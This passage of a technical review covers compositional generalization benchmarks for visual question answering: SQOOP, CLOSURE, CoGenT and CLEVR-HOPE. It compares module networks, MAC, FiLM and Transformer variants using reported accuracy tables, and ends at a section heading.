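The tree and the chain both assign one module to each word, so this assignment can't explain the tree's success. The tree also doesn't strictly force each module to handle only its own word. At k = 1, an A module could mark B as well as A without lowering its training score. The tree only makes the reusable solution easier to learn, which was enough for it to succeed in these experiments.

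### Different random seeds, different answers

Bahdanau and colleagues also checked whether five chains trained at k = 1 from different random starts gave the same answers on the unseen pairs. The chains had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.05, where 1 means that all the runs agree and about 0 means that they agree no more often than by chance.

Low accuracy alone would not have revealed this. Five networks that had learned the same wrong rule, like the colour-following classifiers of Scimeca and colleagues, would also score badly, but they would give the same answers. The chains shared no such rule. The training data did not determine the answers for unseen pairs, and each run produced different ones.

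MAC's results also varied between runs. At k = 1, its error rate on unseen pairs was only about 0.5% in 3 of 15 runs, while FiLM's was about 30% in every run. MAC's average of 13.67% therefore represents neither the 3 successful runs nor the other 12, which averaged about 17% if the figure covers the same 15 runs. Training accuracy was almost perfect in nearly all the runs, successful or not.

The successful runs differed in that one unit focused strongly on the word for X and another on the word for Y. Bahdanau and colleagues measured this with an attention quality score. For each of the two object words, they took the attention from the unit that focused on it most, ignoring any attention to the relation word, and the score was the lower of the two values. A score of 1 means that each word has its own unit, and 0 means that no unit attends to one of the words. Every run that generalized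 perfectly scored close to 1.

Separate attention does not seem sufficient, though. When the researchers fixed the attention by hand, so that the first six units attended to X and the last six to Y, the network did worse than in the successful runs. They suspect the fixed weights interfered with how MAC attends to the image.

MAC's error rate varied with its size. It was 28.67% with a single unit and 9.11% with 24. Doubling the width of each unit from 128 to 256 reduced errors to 4.62%, but doubling it again raised them to 8.37%. Each figure is an average of only five runs with a large spread, and Bahdanau and colleagues do not consider any of the changes a significant step towards matching the tree. They think having many units helps because each extra unit is another chance for one of them to settle on the right word. Weight decay, a standard technique that penalizes large weights to prevent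 overfitting, increased errors at every strength they tried.

### Learning the structure instead of fixing it

The experimenters had chosen both the tree and the assignment of words to modules. They then fixed one and tried to have the network learn the other.

In the layout experiment, the network mixed the answers of a tree and a chain with shared modules, and training could adjust the probability given to the tree. The researchers used two kinds of module. In a Residual module, all the weights depend on the word. In a Find module, the main weights are the same for all words, and the word only sets multipliers. At k = 1, the results depended mostly on the starting probability:

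| Module | Tree probability at start | Tree probability after training | Errors on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.89% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.64% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.16% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.54% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.78% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.41% |

A network that started with a low probability for the tree layout never found it. Bahdanau and colleagues note that even 0.1 is a generous starting probability, because realistic questions allow a huge number of layouts and a learner would rarely try the right one as often as a tenth of the time.

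The Residual network that started at 0.5 made few errors although it never settled on a layout. On its own, the tree half was right about 99% of the time and the chain half about 60%. Because the tree had 56% of the weight, its answer prevailed when it was confident, even if the chain was confident in a wrong answer. In those cases, the network's answer was correct but its confidence was low.

Training at k = 1 probably did little to favour the tree, because a chain can also fit the few questions that occur there. At k = 18, where a chain would have to handle 18 partners for each object, the same network raised the tree's probability from 0.5 to 0.99. The network thus learned the right layout when trained on many pairs, but not at k = 1, where the tree was most needed to handle unseen pairs.

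In the attention experiment, the tree was fixed and each module had to learn which words of the question to use. Its average errors on unseen pairs, compared with MAC's, were:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with learned attention | 27.19% | 2.82% | 0.16% |
| MAC | 13.67% | 9.21% | 0.53% |

The averages again don't show how much the runs differed. At k = 2, nine of the ten tree networks were almost perfect and the tenth had a 26% error rate, while only one of ten MAC runs succeeded. The fixed tree therefore made success much more likely when each object had two partners, although it didn't help at k = 1.

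At k = 1, either object word may be enough to identify the pair, so a module that reads the wrong one isn't penalized in training. Adding a second partner makes such a difference because A then no longer determines whether the question is about B or G, so the network has to use the second word. At k = 1, only networks with sharply separated attention generalized well, but at k = 2 many did so with an attention score of only about 0.6.

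Vani, Schwarzer and Lu (2021) later looked for a training signal that would favour the right layouts. In *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, they treat layouts as sentences in a language that the network develops. They borrow an idea from research on how human languages evolve, in which each generation learns the language from the one before it and regular patterns survive best. With limited supervision, networks trained this way recovered more of the correct structure than the same networks trained without the method. The method also improved accuracy on new question structures.

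### The objection that the tree contains the answer

The comparison with MAC and FiLM is uneven because the tree network's designers built in the knowledge that a SQOOP question involves two objects and a comparison, so the network didn't have to learn it. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that the design required "a significant amount of prior knowledge about the task". Building in that knowledge is unusually easy for SQOOP, since all 5,040 questions have the same structure and one layout works for all of them.

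Given this objection, the near-perfect scores show only that a network can learn reusable modules from 144 questions if someone supplies the right connections. Module networks may be no better at finding the structure of a task themselves, and the experiments with learned layouts suggest that they often fail to find it.

Studies outside VQA support the same conclusion. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated artificial tasks from known rules and gave each modular network as many modules as there were rules. These networks did best when the researchers assigned each module to its rule. When the networks had to learn the assignment, they only slightly outperformed an undivided network, and sometimes left one module unused while another covered two rules.

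Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically for linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. The tasks they analyse have a systematic solution, but a network without modules, trained in the usual way, doesn't find it. A modular network finds it, but only if its modules perfectly separate the systematic part of the task from the rest. The proof covers only a simple family of tasks, although experiments with a convolutional network on handwritten numbers gave results consistent with it.

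Networks without a supplied layout still struggle with SQOOP. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, left module networks out of their comparison because someone would have to supply the layout and word assignments by hand. Their model, SyncNet, has six modules with no assigned roles, which take in different parts of the image and exchange messages through a shared channel. SyncNet scored 72.9% on unseen pairs at k = 1, 81.1% at k = 2 and 96.3% at k = 4. The comparison included FiLM and a Transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), and the next best model scored 5.1 points lower than SyncNet at k = 1.

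These models all had near-perfect accuracy on seen pairs at every k. Willems and colleagues used only seen pairs to decide which version of each model to test, so they did not select models for their accuracy on unseen pairs. They did not run MAC, whose average accuracy of about 86% in the original study is well above SyncNet's 72.9%. This comparison is rough because the two studies trained their models differently, but it gives no sign that eight years of new designs have solved the hardest split without help.

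SyncNet's results also don't depend on its most unusual feature, a system of phases that determines which modules exchange messages. A version that routed messages by their content scored 72.5%. A version in which all modules shared one set of weights scored lower, at 67.0%, though it was also smaller. Accuracy fell to exactly chance when the researchers removed each module's learned preference for a region of the image.

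### How finely to divide the modules

Even if the layout is given, a designer has to decide how much work each module should do. One module could handle all colours, or red and blue could each have their own. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix investigated this choice in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, and gave the networks the correct layout throughout.

They first made SQOOP harder by showing only the two objects named in the question. In the original version, A and G often appear together in training images even if no question compares them. In the new version, each object appears with only one other object in the whole training set. The tree networks lost their near-perfect scores:

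| Model | Five objects per image | Two objects per image |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with Residual modules | 99.96% | 88.5% |
| Tree with Find modules | 99.8% | 84% |
| MAC | 84% | 66% |
| FiLM | 70% | 77% |

The tree's original success thus depended partly on varied images. If A only ever appears next to B, the A module can rely on any feature that distinguishes the two, without learning what an A looks like, and that feature may fail when the other object is a G. FiLM's improvement is harder to explain, but images with two objects are also easier in other respects because they contain no distractors.

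D'Amario and colleagues then built a set of tasks called VQA-MNIST from handwritten digits that vary in colour, brightness and size, with 450 possible combinations. They compared networks that had a single module for all sub-tasks, one for each group of related sub-tasks (such as all colours), or one for each sub-task. They also varied which stage they divided this way: the image encoder, the modules in the middle, or the final classifier.

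Dividing the encoder into groups worked better on new combinations than using a single shared encoder or a separate encoder for every sub-task. In some tests, it raised accuracy by about 15 points over the shared encoder. All the designs scored close to 100% on familiar combinations.

Finer division leaves each module with fewer training examples, which might have explained why the finest division did not perform best. To check this, the researchers repeated two tests with 2.1 million training examples instead of 210,000, without adding any combinations. Accuracy on new combinations did not improve. They ran each model only once at this size, and some runs stopped early for lack of computing time, although training had levelled off by then.

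On CoGenT, where cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and test, they changed an existing module network called Vector-NMN. They replaced its shared encoder with eight encoders, for colours, shapes, materials and so on, and compared it with the original and with an older design, Tensor-NMN:

| Model | Condition A | Condition B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-NMN | 97.9% | 72.7% | 25.2 |
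| Vector-NMN | 98.0% | 73.2% | 24.8 |
| Vector-NMN with grouped encoders | 94.4% | 77.3% | 17.1 |

The grouped encoders reduced the gap by 7.7 points, but almost half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on familiar combinations. Accuracy on new combinations rose by 4.1 points, with the largest gains on the questions that the colour swap affects most. It rose from 40% to 52% on questions about an object's shape and from 60% to 67% on questions about its colour. The original network's 40% was not far above guessing, so it had learned very little about shape that carried over to Condition B. On questions about whether two objects have the same shape, however, grouping lowered accuracy from 89% to 79%. The grouped version also did worse than the original on new question structures.

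A later study, *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues, 2022), casts doubt on whether modules are the best remedy for new attribute combinations. An ordinary Transformer with no modules, trained on Condition A, scored 78.9% on Condition B, slightly more than the grouped Vector-NMN. Dividing the Transformer into modules raised the score by less than two points. An undivided Transformer that received the question's program instead of its wording scored 81.7%, so the modules added no benefit beyond that of the program alone.

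Yamada and colleagues attribute this to the image features, which were the same in all their models. When they took the features from an object detector trained on a large collection of annotated photographs, the ordinary Transformer's score on Condition B rose from 78.9% to 87.5%, and the other models gained six to seven points. Better image features therefore helped far more than modules did with CoGenT's new colours and shapes, whereas changing the connections between modules raised accuracy on SQOOP's new pairings from chance to near-perfect.

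## Known phrases in new questions: CLOSURE

In CoGenT the new combinations are in the images, and in SQOOP they are new pairs of objects in one fixed form of question. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) looked for a gap caused by the structure of the question. It tested CLEVR-trained models on ordinary CLEVR images, with questions built entirely from CLEVR phrases, where only the position of one kind of phrase was new.

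### Seven new places for "the same size as"

A CLEVR question can pick out an object by its attributes ("the brown cube"), by its position ("the ball behind the brown cube") or by a match with another object ("the ball that is the same size as the brown cube"). CLEVR's templates allow position phrases almost anywhere but matching phrases in only a few places. Matching phrases never occur in questions that compare two objects, or next to "and" or "or". They also never contain a position phrase or appear inside one.

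Bahdanau and colleagues found seven templates in which a match could replace a position and still give a sensible question. They wrote 3,600 test questions for each. These examples follow their templates:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Position inside a match | Is there a cube that is the same size as the ball behind the cylinder? |
| Match inside a position | Is there a cube behind the ball that is the same size as the cylinder? |
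| Comparison | There is another ball that is the same size as the brown cube; does it have the same color as the cylinder? |
| Comparison with a position | There is another ball that is the same size as the brown cube; does it have the same color as the cylinder left of the red ball? |
| "Or" | How many things are cubes or balls that are the same size as the cylinder? |
| "Or" with a position | How many things are cubes behind the ball or cylinders that are the same color as the red cube? |
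| "And" with a position | What color is the cube that is left of the ball and is the same size as the cylinder? |

The program for the comparison example has five stages:

1. Take all the objects and keep the brown cube.
2. Find every other object of the same size.
3. Keep the ball among them and read its colour.
4. Take all the objects again, keep the cylinder and read its colour.
5. Compare the two colours.

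Stages 1 to 3 could all come from one training question, which ends "what is its color?" Stages 4 and 5 could come from another, in which stage 2 looks for objects behind the brown cube. The direct links between stages also occur in training, which includes both reading a colour after a size match and comparing two colours. But a size match and a colour comparison never occur in the same training program. If stage 3 passed on only a colour, stage 5 would get the same kind of input as in training, but a trained network may pass on more.

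### Near-perfect on CLEVR, 25% to 99% on CLOSURE

MAC and FiLM work directly from the question. The other three models first translate it into a program, using a network trained on all 700,000 CLEVR questions and their programs. NS-VQA then runs the program as symbolic code on a list of the objects. Tensor-NMN, the program-based model of 2017, and Vector-NMN, a new design, run it with neural modules. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

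| Test | MAC | FiLM | NS-VQA | Tensor-NMN | Vector-NMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All CLEVR questions | 98.5 | 97.0 | 100 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Position inside a match | 99.0 | 93.4 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 97.2 |
| Match inside a position | 76.8 | 62.0 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 97.3 |
| Comparison | 65.3 | 66.2 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 95.3 |
| Comparison with a position | 66.2 | 65.8 | 95.4 | 89.8 | 94.4 |
| "Or" | 75.2 | 34.4 | 69.5 | 34.1 | 64.9 |
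| "Or" with a position | 70.4 | 35.2 | 50.4 | 25.5 | 47.4 |
| "And" with a position | 63.7 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 37.6 | 32.5 |

Some of these scores are close to chance. The answers 1, 2 and 3 are equally common in the "or" questions, so FiLM's 34–35% is about what random guessing among them would score. Comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, so MAC and FiLM scored only about 16 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

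Overall CLEVR accuracy is a rough baseline because some kinds of question are harder than others. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore also measured each model on the CLEVR questions closest to each test, which have a position where the test has a match. FiLM scored 97% on CLEVR overall but only 75% on the questions closest to the test of "or" with a position, which narrows its gap on that test from 62 points to about 40. Against these closer baselines, MAC still lost 20 to 35 points on every test except the one with a position inside a match.

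The NS-VQA results show most directly that the question alone can cause an accuracy gap. The translator was the only trained part of this model, so the model's errors on CLOSURE came from turning questions into programs. It lost 67 points on the "and" questions, even though no image contained a new attribute pair and vision did not fail. On CoGenT, most of the same system's errors probably came from vision.

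In-distribution accuracy also didn't show which training runs did well on the new questions. Across ten runs of NS-VQA, the standard deviation of accuracy was 28 points on the "or" questions but 0.0002 points on CLEVR.

The most recent CLOSURE scores appear to be those Jaiswal and colleagues published in 2024 for IPRM, their network that carries out several operations at once. It averaged about 76% over the seven tests, compared with 74% for MAC. It did much better than MAC on the "and" questions, at 83.1%, but slightly worse on both kinds of comparison, at about 62%. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

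### Why the right program is not enough

A module network ought to do well here, since it can assemble its modules in any order a program requires. To set translation errors aside, Bahdanau and colleagues gave both module networks the correct programs. Each cell shows accuracy on CLOSURE, followed by accuracy on the closest CLEVR questions:

| Test | Tensor-NMN | Vector-NMN |
|---|---|---|
| Position inside a match | 98.1% / 98.3% | 98.5% / 98.5% |
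| Match inside a position | 79.3% / 98.3% | 98.7% / 98.5% |
| Comparison | 90.7% / 99.2% | 98.5% / 99.4% |
| Comparison with a position | 91.2% / 98.9% | 98.4% / 98.9% |
| "Or" | 44.8% / 94.4% | 91.5% / 92.7% |
| "Or" with a position | 47.9% / 93.1% | 88.6% / 89.9% |
| "And" with a position | 64.9% / 99.0% | 86.3% / 98.1% |

Tensor-NMN still lost about half its accuracy on the "or" questions, so its modules don't work properly in every arrangement. The researchers suspected that the cause was the format in which modules exchange results. Each module passes on a tensor, here a grid with many features at each position. Only the module at the start of a program receives the image, so everything later modules need has to pass through these grids. A grid has ample room for traces of earlier operations, and a later module can come to depend on those traces, which are always there in training but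 change in a new arrangement.

Vector-NMN modules pass much less information to each other. Each module keeps only the highest value of each feature across the image, which reduces the grid to a single vector. The next module receives the image again and uses the vector to help set the multipliers and offsets it applies to the image features, as in FiLM. All modules also share the same image filters.

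Vector-NMN differs from Tensor-NMN in several ways, so the researchers built two intermediate versions to find out which differences mattered. One gave every Tensor-NMN module direct access to the image. The other also shared the filters but still passed on whole grids. Both did worse than Vector-NMN on CLOSURE, which suggests that reducing the grid to a vector was a key cause of the improvement. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the version with shared filters scored only 94.8% on CLEVR itself and combined each module's output with the image differently from Vector-NMN.

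Vector-NMN still lost 12 points on "and" questions when given the correct program, and far more when it had to translate the question into a program itself. Bahdanau and colleagues also leave open why Tensor-NMN did so badly when similar modules, connected as a tree, were almost perfect on SQOOP.

### Thirty-six examples of each kind

The researchers then trained some of the models further on the CLEVR training data mixed with 36 questions from each test, 252 in all, each repeated 300 times. As with fine-tuning on CoGenT, the scores afterwards show only how much data it takes to correct the fault.

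NS-VQA reached 100% on all seven tests when given the correct programs for the new questions. When it had to find programs by trial and error, keeping those that led to the right answer, it scored over 99% on six tests but only 51.2% on the "and" questions. The trained translator gave the right "and" programs such a low probability that the search never tried them, so it had no successes to learn from.

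MAC, which has no programs to search for, improved from 63.7% to 93.0% on the "and" questions. But on comparisons it reached only 80.7%, 18 points below its accuracy on the closest CLEVR questions, and results varied widely between runs. With a few examples, the program-based models either recovered almost completely or hardly improved, while MAC improved on nearly everything but often without recovering fully.

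### Modules built from Transformer layers

Yamada and colleagues asked whether modules would also help a Transformer. A standard Transformer sends every question through the same 12 layers. Their Transformer Module Network instead has a module of one or more layers for each operation, such as counting or keeping objects of one colour, and assembles the modules according to the question's program. For CLEVR each module is a single layer, so a program of 18 operations produces an 18-layer network.

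Each module receives a set of vectors for the regions of the image, a summary vector, and the argument of its operation, such as "red". It updates the vectors and passes them on, and a classifier predicts the answer from the final summary vector. The "stack" version runs all the modules in one sequence, while the "tree" version runs the two halves of a comparison or an "or" question separately and merges them with a further module.

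The researchers gave the module networks the correct programs. For a fairer comparison, they also trained a standard Transformer that receives the program as a list of symbols in place of the question:

| Model | CLEVR | CLOSURE, average of seven tests | CoGenT, Condition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 97.4% | 57.4% | 78.9% |
| Transformer given the program | 97.1% | 64.5% | 81.7% |
| Transformer modules, stack | 98.0% | 90.9% | 80.6% |
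| Transformer modules, tree | 97.9% | 95.4% | 80.1% |
| Vector-NMN given the program | 98.0% | 94.4% | 73.2% |

Five models that score within a point of each other on CLEVR differ by up to 38 points on CLOSURE. A sixth, the pretrained model MDETR, had the highest accuracy of the six on CLEVR (99.7%) and the lowest on CLOSURE (53.3%). It got only 8.6% of the "and" questions right.

Giving the Transformer the program alone raised its accuracy on CLOSURE by seven points, and splitting it into a tree of modules added another 31. In one example, Yamada and colleagues traced which parts of the program and the image the Transformer without modules attended to. The question required matching objects by material before applying an "or" and counting. The network seemed to process the "or" and the count at the same layers as in a familiar question, and to process the match only afterwards, too late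 to use it.

Assembling layers to fit the question was not enough, because accuracy on CLOSURE depended mostly on whether an operation always used the same module. When the researchers chose each module by its place in the program (first, second and so on) instead of by its operation, the stack version scored only 68.4%. With the same number of modules (12), each responsible for a fixed group of operations, it scored 93.7% if the operations in a group were similar and 93.0% if the groups were random, so it made little difference which operations shared a module.

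The tree version's success also complicates the explanation for Vector-NMN's results. Transformer modules pass on vectors for all the image regions, and only the first module receives the original image features, much as in Tensor-NMN. They still did slightly better on CLOSURE than Vector-NMN, so a network can generalize to new question structures without reducing each result to one vector.

Different changes improve results on CoGenT and CLOSURE. On CoGenT, image features from a detector trained on photographs helped far more than modules did. On CLOSURE, the same features added less than five points to the standard Transformer and nothing to the one given the program. A model can therefore have a small gap on one test and a large gap on the other, and improvement on CoGenT is not evidence of improvement on CLOSURE.

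### Photographs

To test whether the benefit extends to photographs, Yamada and colleagues wrote GQA-SGL, a set of 200 questions that combine phrases from an existing photograph dataset, GQA, in new ways. The standard Transformer's accuracy fell from 67.6% on familiar questions of the same four types to 47.7% on the new questions, a drop of about 20 points. The tree of modules fell from 65.2% to 53.7%, a drop of 11.5 points.

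The test is too small to support strong conclusions. The Transformer given the program scored 52.2%, and the tree answered just three more questions correctly. Guessing would score about 50% on two of the four question types, and the tree scored 56.0% on one of them (yes-or-no checks) and 47.2% on the other (choices between two options).

Du and colleagues later reported 61.4% on GQA-SGL for DEAL, which receives no programs. The same network scored 54.6% without its two extra training goals, so the goals added 6.8 points here, compared with 3.9 on CoGenT's Condition B. MDETR, with much larger pretraining, scored 59.0%.

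A larger test on photographs separates new combinations in the question from those in the image. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Sourced Compositional Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, selected 35,000 GQA questions with pairs of concepts that never occur together in the training data. A small model, CFR, scored 74.8% when only a pair of words was new, 72.2% when only a pair of things in the image was new, and 73.4% when the new pair joined a word with something in the image. When a question had all three kinds of new pair, it scored 69.8%. New word pairs thus lowered this model's accuracy least of the three. But a new pair of words, such as "white" and "dog", is a much smaller change than the new question structures in CLOSURE.

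### A more varied mix of training questions

Another approach is to change the training questions instead of the model. In *D3*, Rahimi, D'Amario and colleagues (2023) kept the number of questions fixed and replaced 30% of them with simpler, more varied ones. They used their own CLEVR-style tests, not CLOSURE.

In one experiment, counting questions mentioned only colour and size during training, and questions about whether something exists mentioned only colour and shape. The test swapped these pairings. In a second experiment, each kind of comparison question always identified its objects by the same attribute during training, such as material for size comparisons, and by other attributes in the test. In both experiments, the replacements were short questions with a single attribute, such as "Is there a shiny object?"

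A third experiment used longer questions, with two spatial relations each, and again tied certain attributes and directions to counting and others to existence. Here the replacements had one spatial relation and no restrictions on what could go together. Accuracy on the new combinations changed as follows:

| Model | Two attributes | Comparisons | Two spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 33.6% → 64.2% | 49.3% → 56.3% | 31.3% → 46.9% |
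| MAC | 46.6% → 71.1% | 53.3% → 56.6% | 29.2% → 64.0% |
| Vector-NMN | 42.8% → 60.2% | 58.4% → 73.3% | 36.7% → 61.0% |

All three models improved in every experiment, and the gains can't come from a larger training set. But FiLM and MAC stayed close to chance on comparisons, where the answer is yes or no. A larger share of simple questions didn't always help. In the third experiment, increasing it from 30% to 90% raised FiLM's accuracy to 50.0% but lowered MAC's to 55.5%.

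The errors reveal a shortcut much like the cube rule. After training on the restricted questions with two spatial relations, MAC gave the wrong type of answer about 48% of the time, answering a yes-or-no question with a number or a "how many" question with "yes" or "no". It had evidently learned to tell the two types apart by the attributes and directions they mentioned. Adding the varied questions reduced these errors to 9%. Short questions that kept the restricted pairings barely improved accuracy on new pairings, so the benefit came from variety, not shortness.

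Rahimi and colleagues argue that variety helps even when it doesn't bring the training data closer to the test, but in these experiments it partly does bring them closer. The unrestricted short questions include pairings that the original training set lacked, so only the use of those pairings in longer questions is still new. The test images also come from CoGenT's Condition B, where the colours are swapped, so the remaining errors reflect both unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar objects.

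A weakness of the translator used for CLOSURE is that it treats "keep grey objects" and "keep brown objects" as unrelated symbols. In the study, a translator with separate outputs for the operation and its argument produced correct programs over 40% more often on the first two tasks.

The gains were smaller on photographs. Rahimi and colleagues trained MAC on counting questions that mentioned colours only in connection with cars, then tested it on longer questions about the colours of other things. Replacing some of the training questions with short ones about colour raised its accuracy from 63.9% to 69.5%.

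## Holding out one attribute pair at a time: CLEVR-HOPE

CoGenT always leaves out the same eight pairs of colour and shape. To compare many missing pairs, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues built CLEVR-HOPE (CLEVR Held-Out Pair Evaluation). It consists of 29 CLEVR-style datasets, each leaving out one pair of attribute values, such as rubber cylinder or large cyan.

CLEVR's four attribute types (size, colour, material and shape) form six pairs of types. CLEVR-HOPE holds out five value pairs for each, except for size and material, which have only four possible combinations. To choose the first six value pairs, the researchers tested LXMERT, a pretrained model, on single attributes and picked the size, colour, material and shape that it handled worst. They then used all six pairs of these four values: large, cyan, rubber and cylinder. Nearly all the other pairs come from four objects picked at random.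 Results for the two groups were similar, so the deliberate choice doesn't seem to have distorted the averages.

### One pair, five datasets

Each held-out pair has its own training set and four test sets. For rubber cylinder, they are:

| Dataset | Images | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ordinary scenes with no rubber cylinder | About 560,000; none mentions a rubber cylinder | What shape is the blue metal thing that is as big as the grey cube? |
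| Seen pairs, full scenes | As in training | About 120,000, as in training | How many large red rubber things are there? |
| Unseen pair, full scenes | At least one rubber cylinder in each | About 15,000; all mention a rubber cylinder | Is the large metal thing the same colour as the small rubber cylinder? |
| Seen pairs, single objects | One object each | Whether the object has a given material and shape, for the other five pairs | Are any rubber spheres visible? |
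| Unseen pair, single objects | One object each | Whether the object is a rubber cylinder | Are there any rubber cylinders? |

The training set still contains many rubber objects and many cylinders, but all the cylinders are metal and all the rubber objects are cubes or spheres.

Removing the pair from the training questions as well as the images avoids a weakness of CoGenT, whose training questions may mention the missing pairs. But it also makes errors harder to interpret. The words "rubber" and "cylinder" never describe the same object in training, so both the phrase and the object are new to the model, and either could cause an error.

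CLEVR-HOPE has no validation sets. The researchers tuned their models on the original CLEVR and recommend that others do the same, so that nobody can pick settings that happen to suit the unseen pairs.

### Why always answering "no" scores 75%

A wrong answer about a full scene could come from poor recognition or poor reasoning. The single-object tests require almost no reasoning, because the only question is whether the one object in the image has two given attributes.

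For every image of a rubber cylinder, the unseen-pair test includes three other images with the same question, position, lighting, size and colour. One changes the material, one the shape and one both (for example, a metal cylinder, a rubber cube and a metal cube). The correct answer is "yes" only for the rubber cylinder, so a model that always answers "no" is right three times out of four.

Two other bad rules also score 75%:

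| Object | Correct answer | Always "no" | "Yes" to cylinders | "Yes" to rubber things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber cylinder | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Metal cylinder | no | no | yes | no |
| Rubber cube | no | no | no | yes |
| Metal cube | no | no | no | no |
| Accuracy | | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A model can therefore reach 75% without combining the two attributes. With enough training data, more than 93% of the combinations of model and held-out pair scored above 75%, and some reached 100%. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues take this as evidence of at least some systematicity. But 75% is a low bar, because a model that scores 80% may recognise only one rubber cylinder in five if it makes no mistakes on the other three images.

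Always answering "no" scores between 66% and 75% on seen pairs, because the researchers removed any image that showed the held-out pair. The score is 66% when the held-out pair combines a size and a material. There are only two sizes and two materials, so each group of four images covers all four combinations. Each group therefore loses one "no" image, and two of the remaining three answers are "no".

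### Three models and several amounts of data

Most of the results come from LXMERT, a Transformer that processes images and text together. A separate object detector, pretrained on other data, finds the objects in the image and supplies their features. The researchers left the detector unchanged and trained two versions of the rest, one starting from LXMERT's published pretrained weights and the other from random weights. The second version matters because LXMERT's pretraining data may have included the held-out pair.

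They also trained Tensor-NMN, a program-based module network from 2017, but only on the first six pairs. Every figure is an average of three runs per pair.

LXMERT was trained on 25,000, 200,000 or 560,000 questions, with the same number of updates each time, so the larger sets only added more distinct questions and images. The version trained from scratch received 481,000 updates of 32 questions each, which is about 27 passes through the largest training set and more than 600 through the smallest.

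### More data raised accuracy but did not close the gap

The detailed results for LXMERT trained from scratch give these averages over all 29 pairs, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Training questions | Full scenes, seen | Full scenes, unseen | Gap in points | Single objects, seen | Single objects, unseen | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 50.5% | 50.0% | 0.5 | 49.9% | 54.9% | −4.9 |
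| 200,000 | 88.5% | 82.8% | 5.7 | 98.1% | 93.7% | 4.3 |
| 560,000 | 96.0% | 90.2% | 5.9 | 99.8% | 93.5% | 6.3 |

The small gaps at 25,000 questions are not evidence of good generalization, because the model had learned very little. On single objects it did worse than a model that always answers "no".

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues conclude that LXMERT's accuracy gap between seen and unseen pairs levels off at 5 to 6 points on full scenes and 6 to 8 points on single objects. On full scenes, accuracy rose by almost the same amount on both kinds of pairs as the training set grew from 200,000 to 560,000 questions. But the model went from making about 1.5 times as many errors on unseen pairs as on seen pairs to making about 2.5 times as many.

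"Levels off" isn't quite accurate for the single-object results. The gap was still growing between the last two sizes, from 4.3 to 6.3 points for the version trained from scratch and from 6.4 to 7.8 for the pretrained one. Accuracy on unseen pairs didn't improve in the version trained from scratch.

When rubber cylinders were held out, the model's accuracy on single objects fell from 91.9% with 200,000 training questions to 80.4% with 560,000, while its accuracy on the other pairs of material and shape rose from 98.7% to 99.9%. If all the errors at 80.4% were on rubber cylinders, the model missed 78% of them. The pretrained version's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 90.3% to 79.3%, although its runs varied widely with 200,000 questions. With more data, the networks may have associated cylinders more strongly with metal, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

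### The gap depends on which pair is missing

Few of the 29 pairs have a gap close to the average of 5 to 6 points. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues sort the pairs by attribute diversity, which they define as the number of possible combinations of the two attribute types. Rubber cylinder has a diversity of 6, because there are two materials and three shapes. One of those six combinations is the held-out pair, so the training set contains only the other five.

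With 560,000 questions, LXMERT trained from scratch had these results:

| Attribute types | Diversity | Full scenes, seen | Full scenes, unseen | Gap in points | Single-object gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and material | 4 | 96.7% | 82.9% | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| Shape with size or material | 6 | 96.4% | 87.1% | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Colour with size or material | 16 | 95.7% | 93.9% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
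| Colour and shape | 24 | 95.2% | 94.5% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The researchers describe the gap as near zero for a diversity of 16 or more and as 7 to 14 points for a diversity of 6. In their detailed results, the gap on full scenes is 8 to 9 points for a diversity of 6 and 13 to 14 points for a diversity of 4, so the 7-to-14-point range seems to cover both diversity levels.

Accuracy on unseen pairs falls as accuracy on seen pairs rises. The training sets with the largest gaps gave the highest accuracy on seen pairs, so someone who chose a training set by the ordinary test would choose the worst one for unseen pairs.

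After training on many cylinders but no cyan ones, the model identified single cyan cylinders with 99.8% accuracy. When rubber cylinders were held out instead, its accuracy on them was only 80.4%.

The pretrained version had slightly smaller gaps on full scenes, at 13.3, 8.2, 1.5 and 0.5 points. Part of the difference comes from failed runs, which have almost no gap and so lower the average gap. For five of the 29 pairs, the pretrained version's accuracy on seen combinations had a standard deviation of 36 to 39 points at the largest size, which is consistent with one run in three falling to around 15–20% accuracy.

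Tensor-NMN's gaps on full scenes follow the same order: 15.3 points for large rubber objects, 8.2 for a diversity of 6, 2.4 for a diversity of 16, and zero for cyan cylinders. This is weak evidence by itself, because only one or two pairs represent each level.

Sorting the pairs by diversity shows that the steady average gap partly hides two opposite trends. Between 200,000 and 560,000 questions, the gap for LXMERT trained from scratch grew from 12.0 to 13.8 points at a low diversity of 4 and shrank from 2.6 to 1.8 points at a high diversity of 16. Tensor-NMN changed more sharply between 400,000 and 560,000 questions, with its gap rising from 9.5 to 15.3 points at a diversity of 4 and falling from 6.2 to 2.4 at 16. The changes for LXMERT are small compared with the variation between pairs, but they suggest that extra data may help where training already includes many combinations and do harm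 where it includes few.

### What a missing pair gives away

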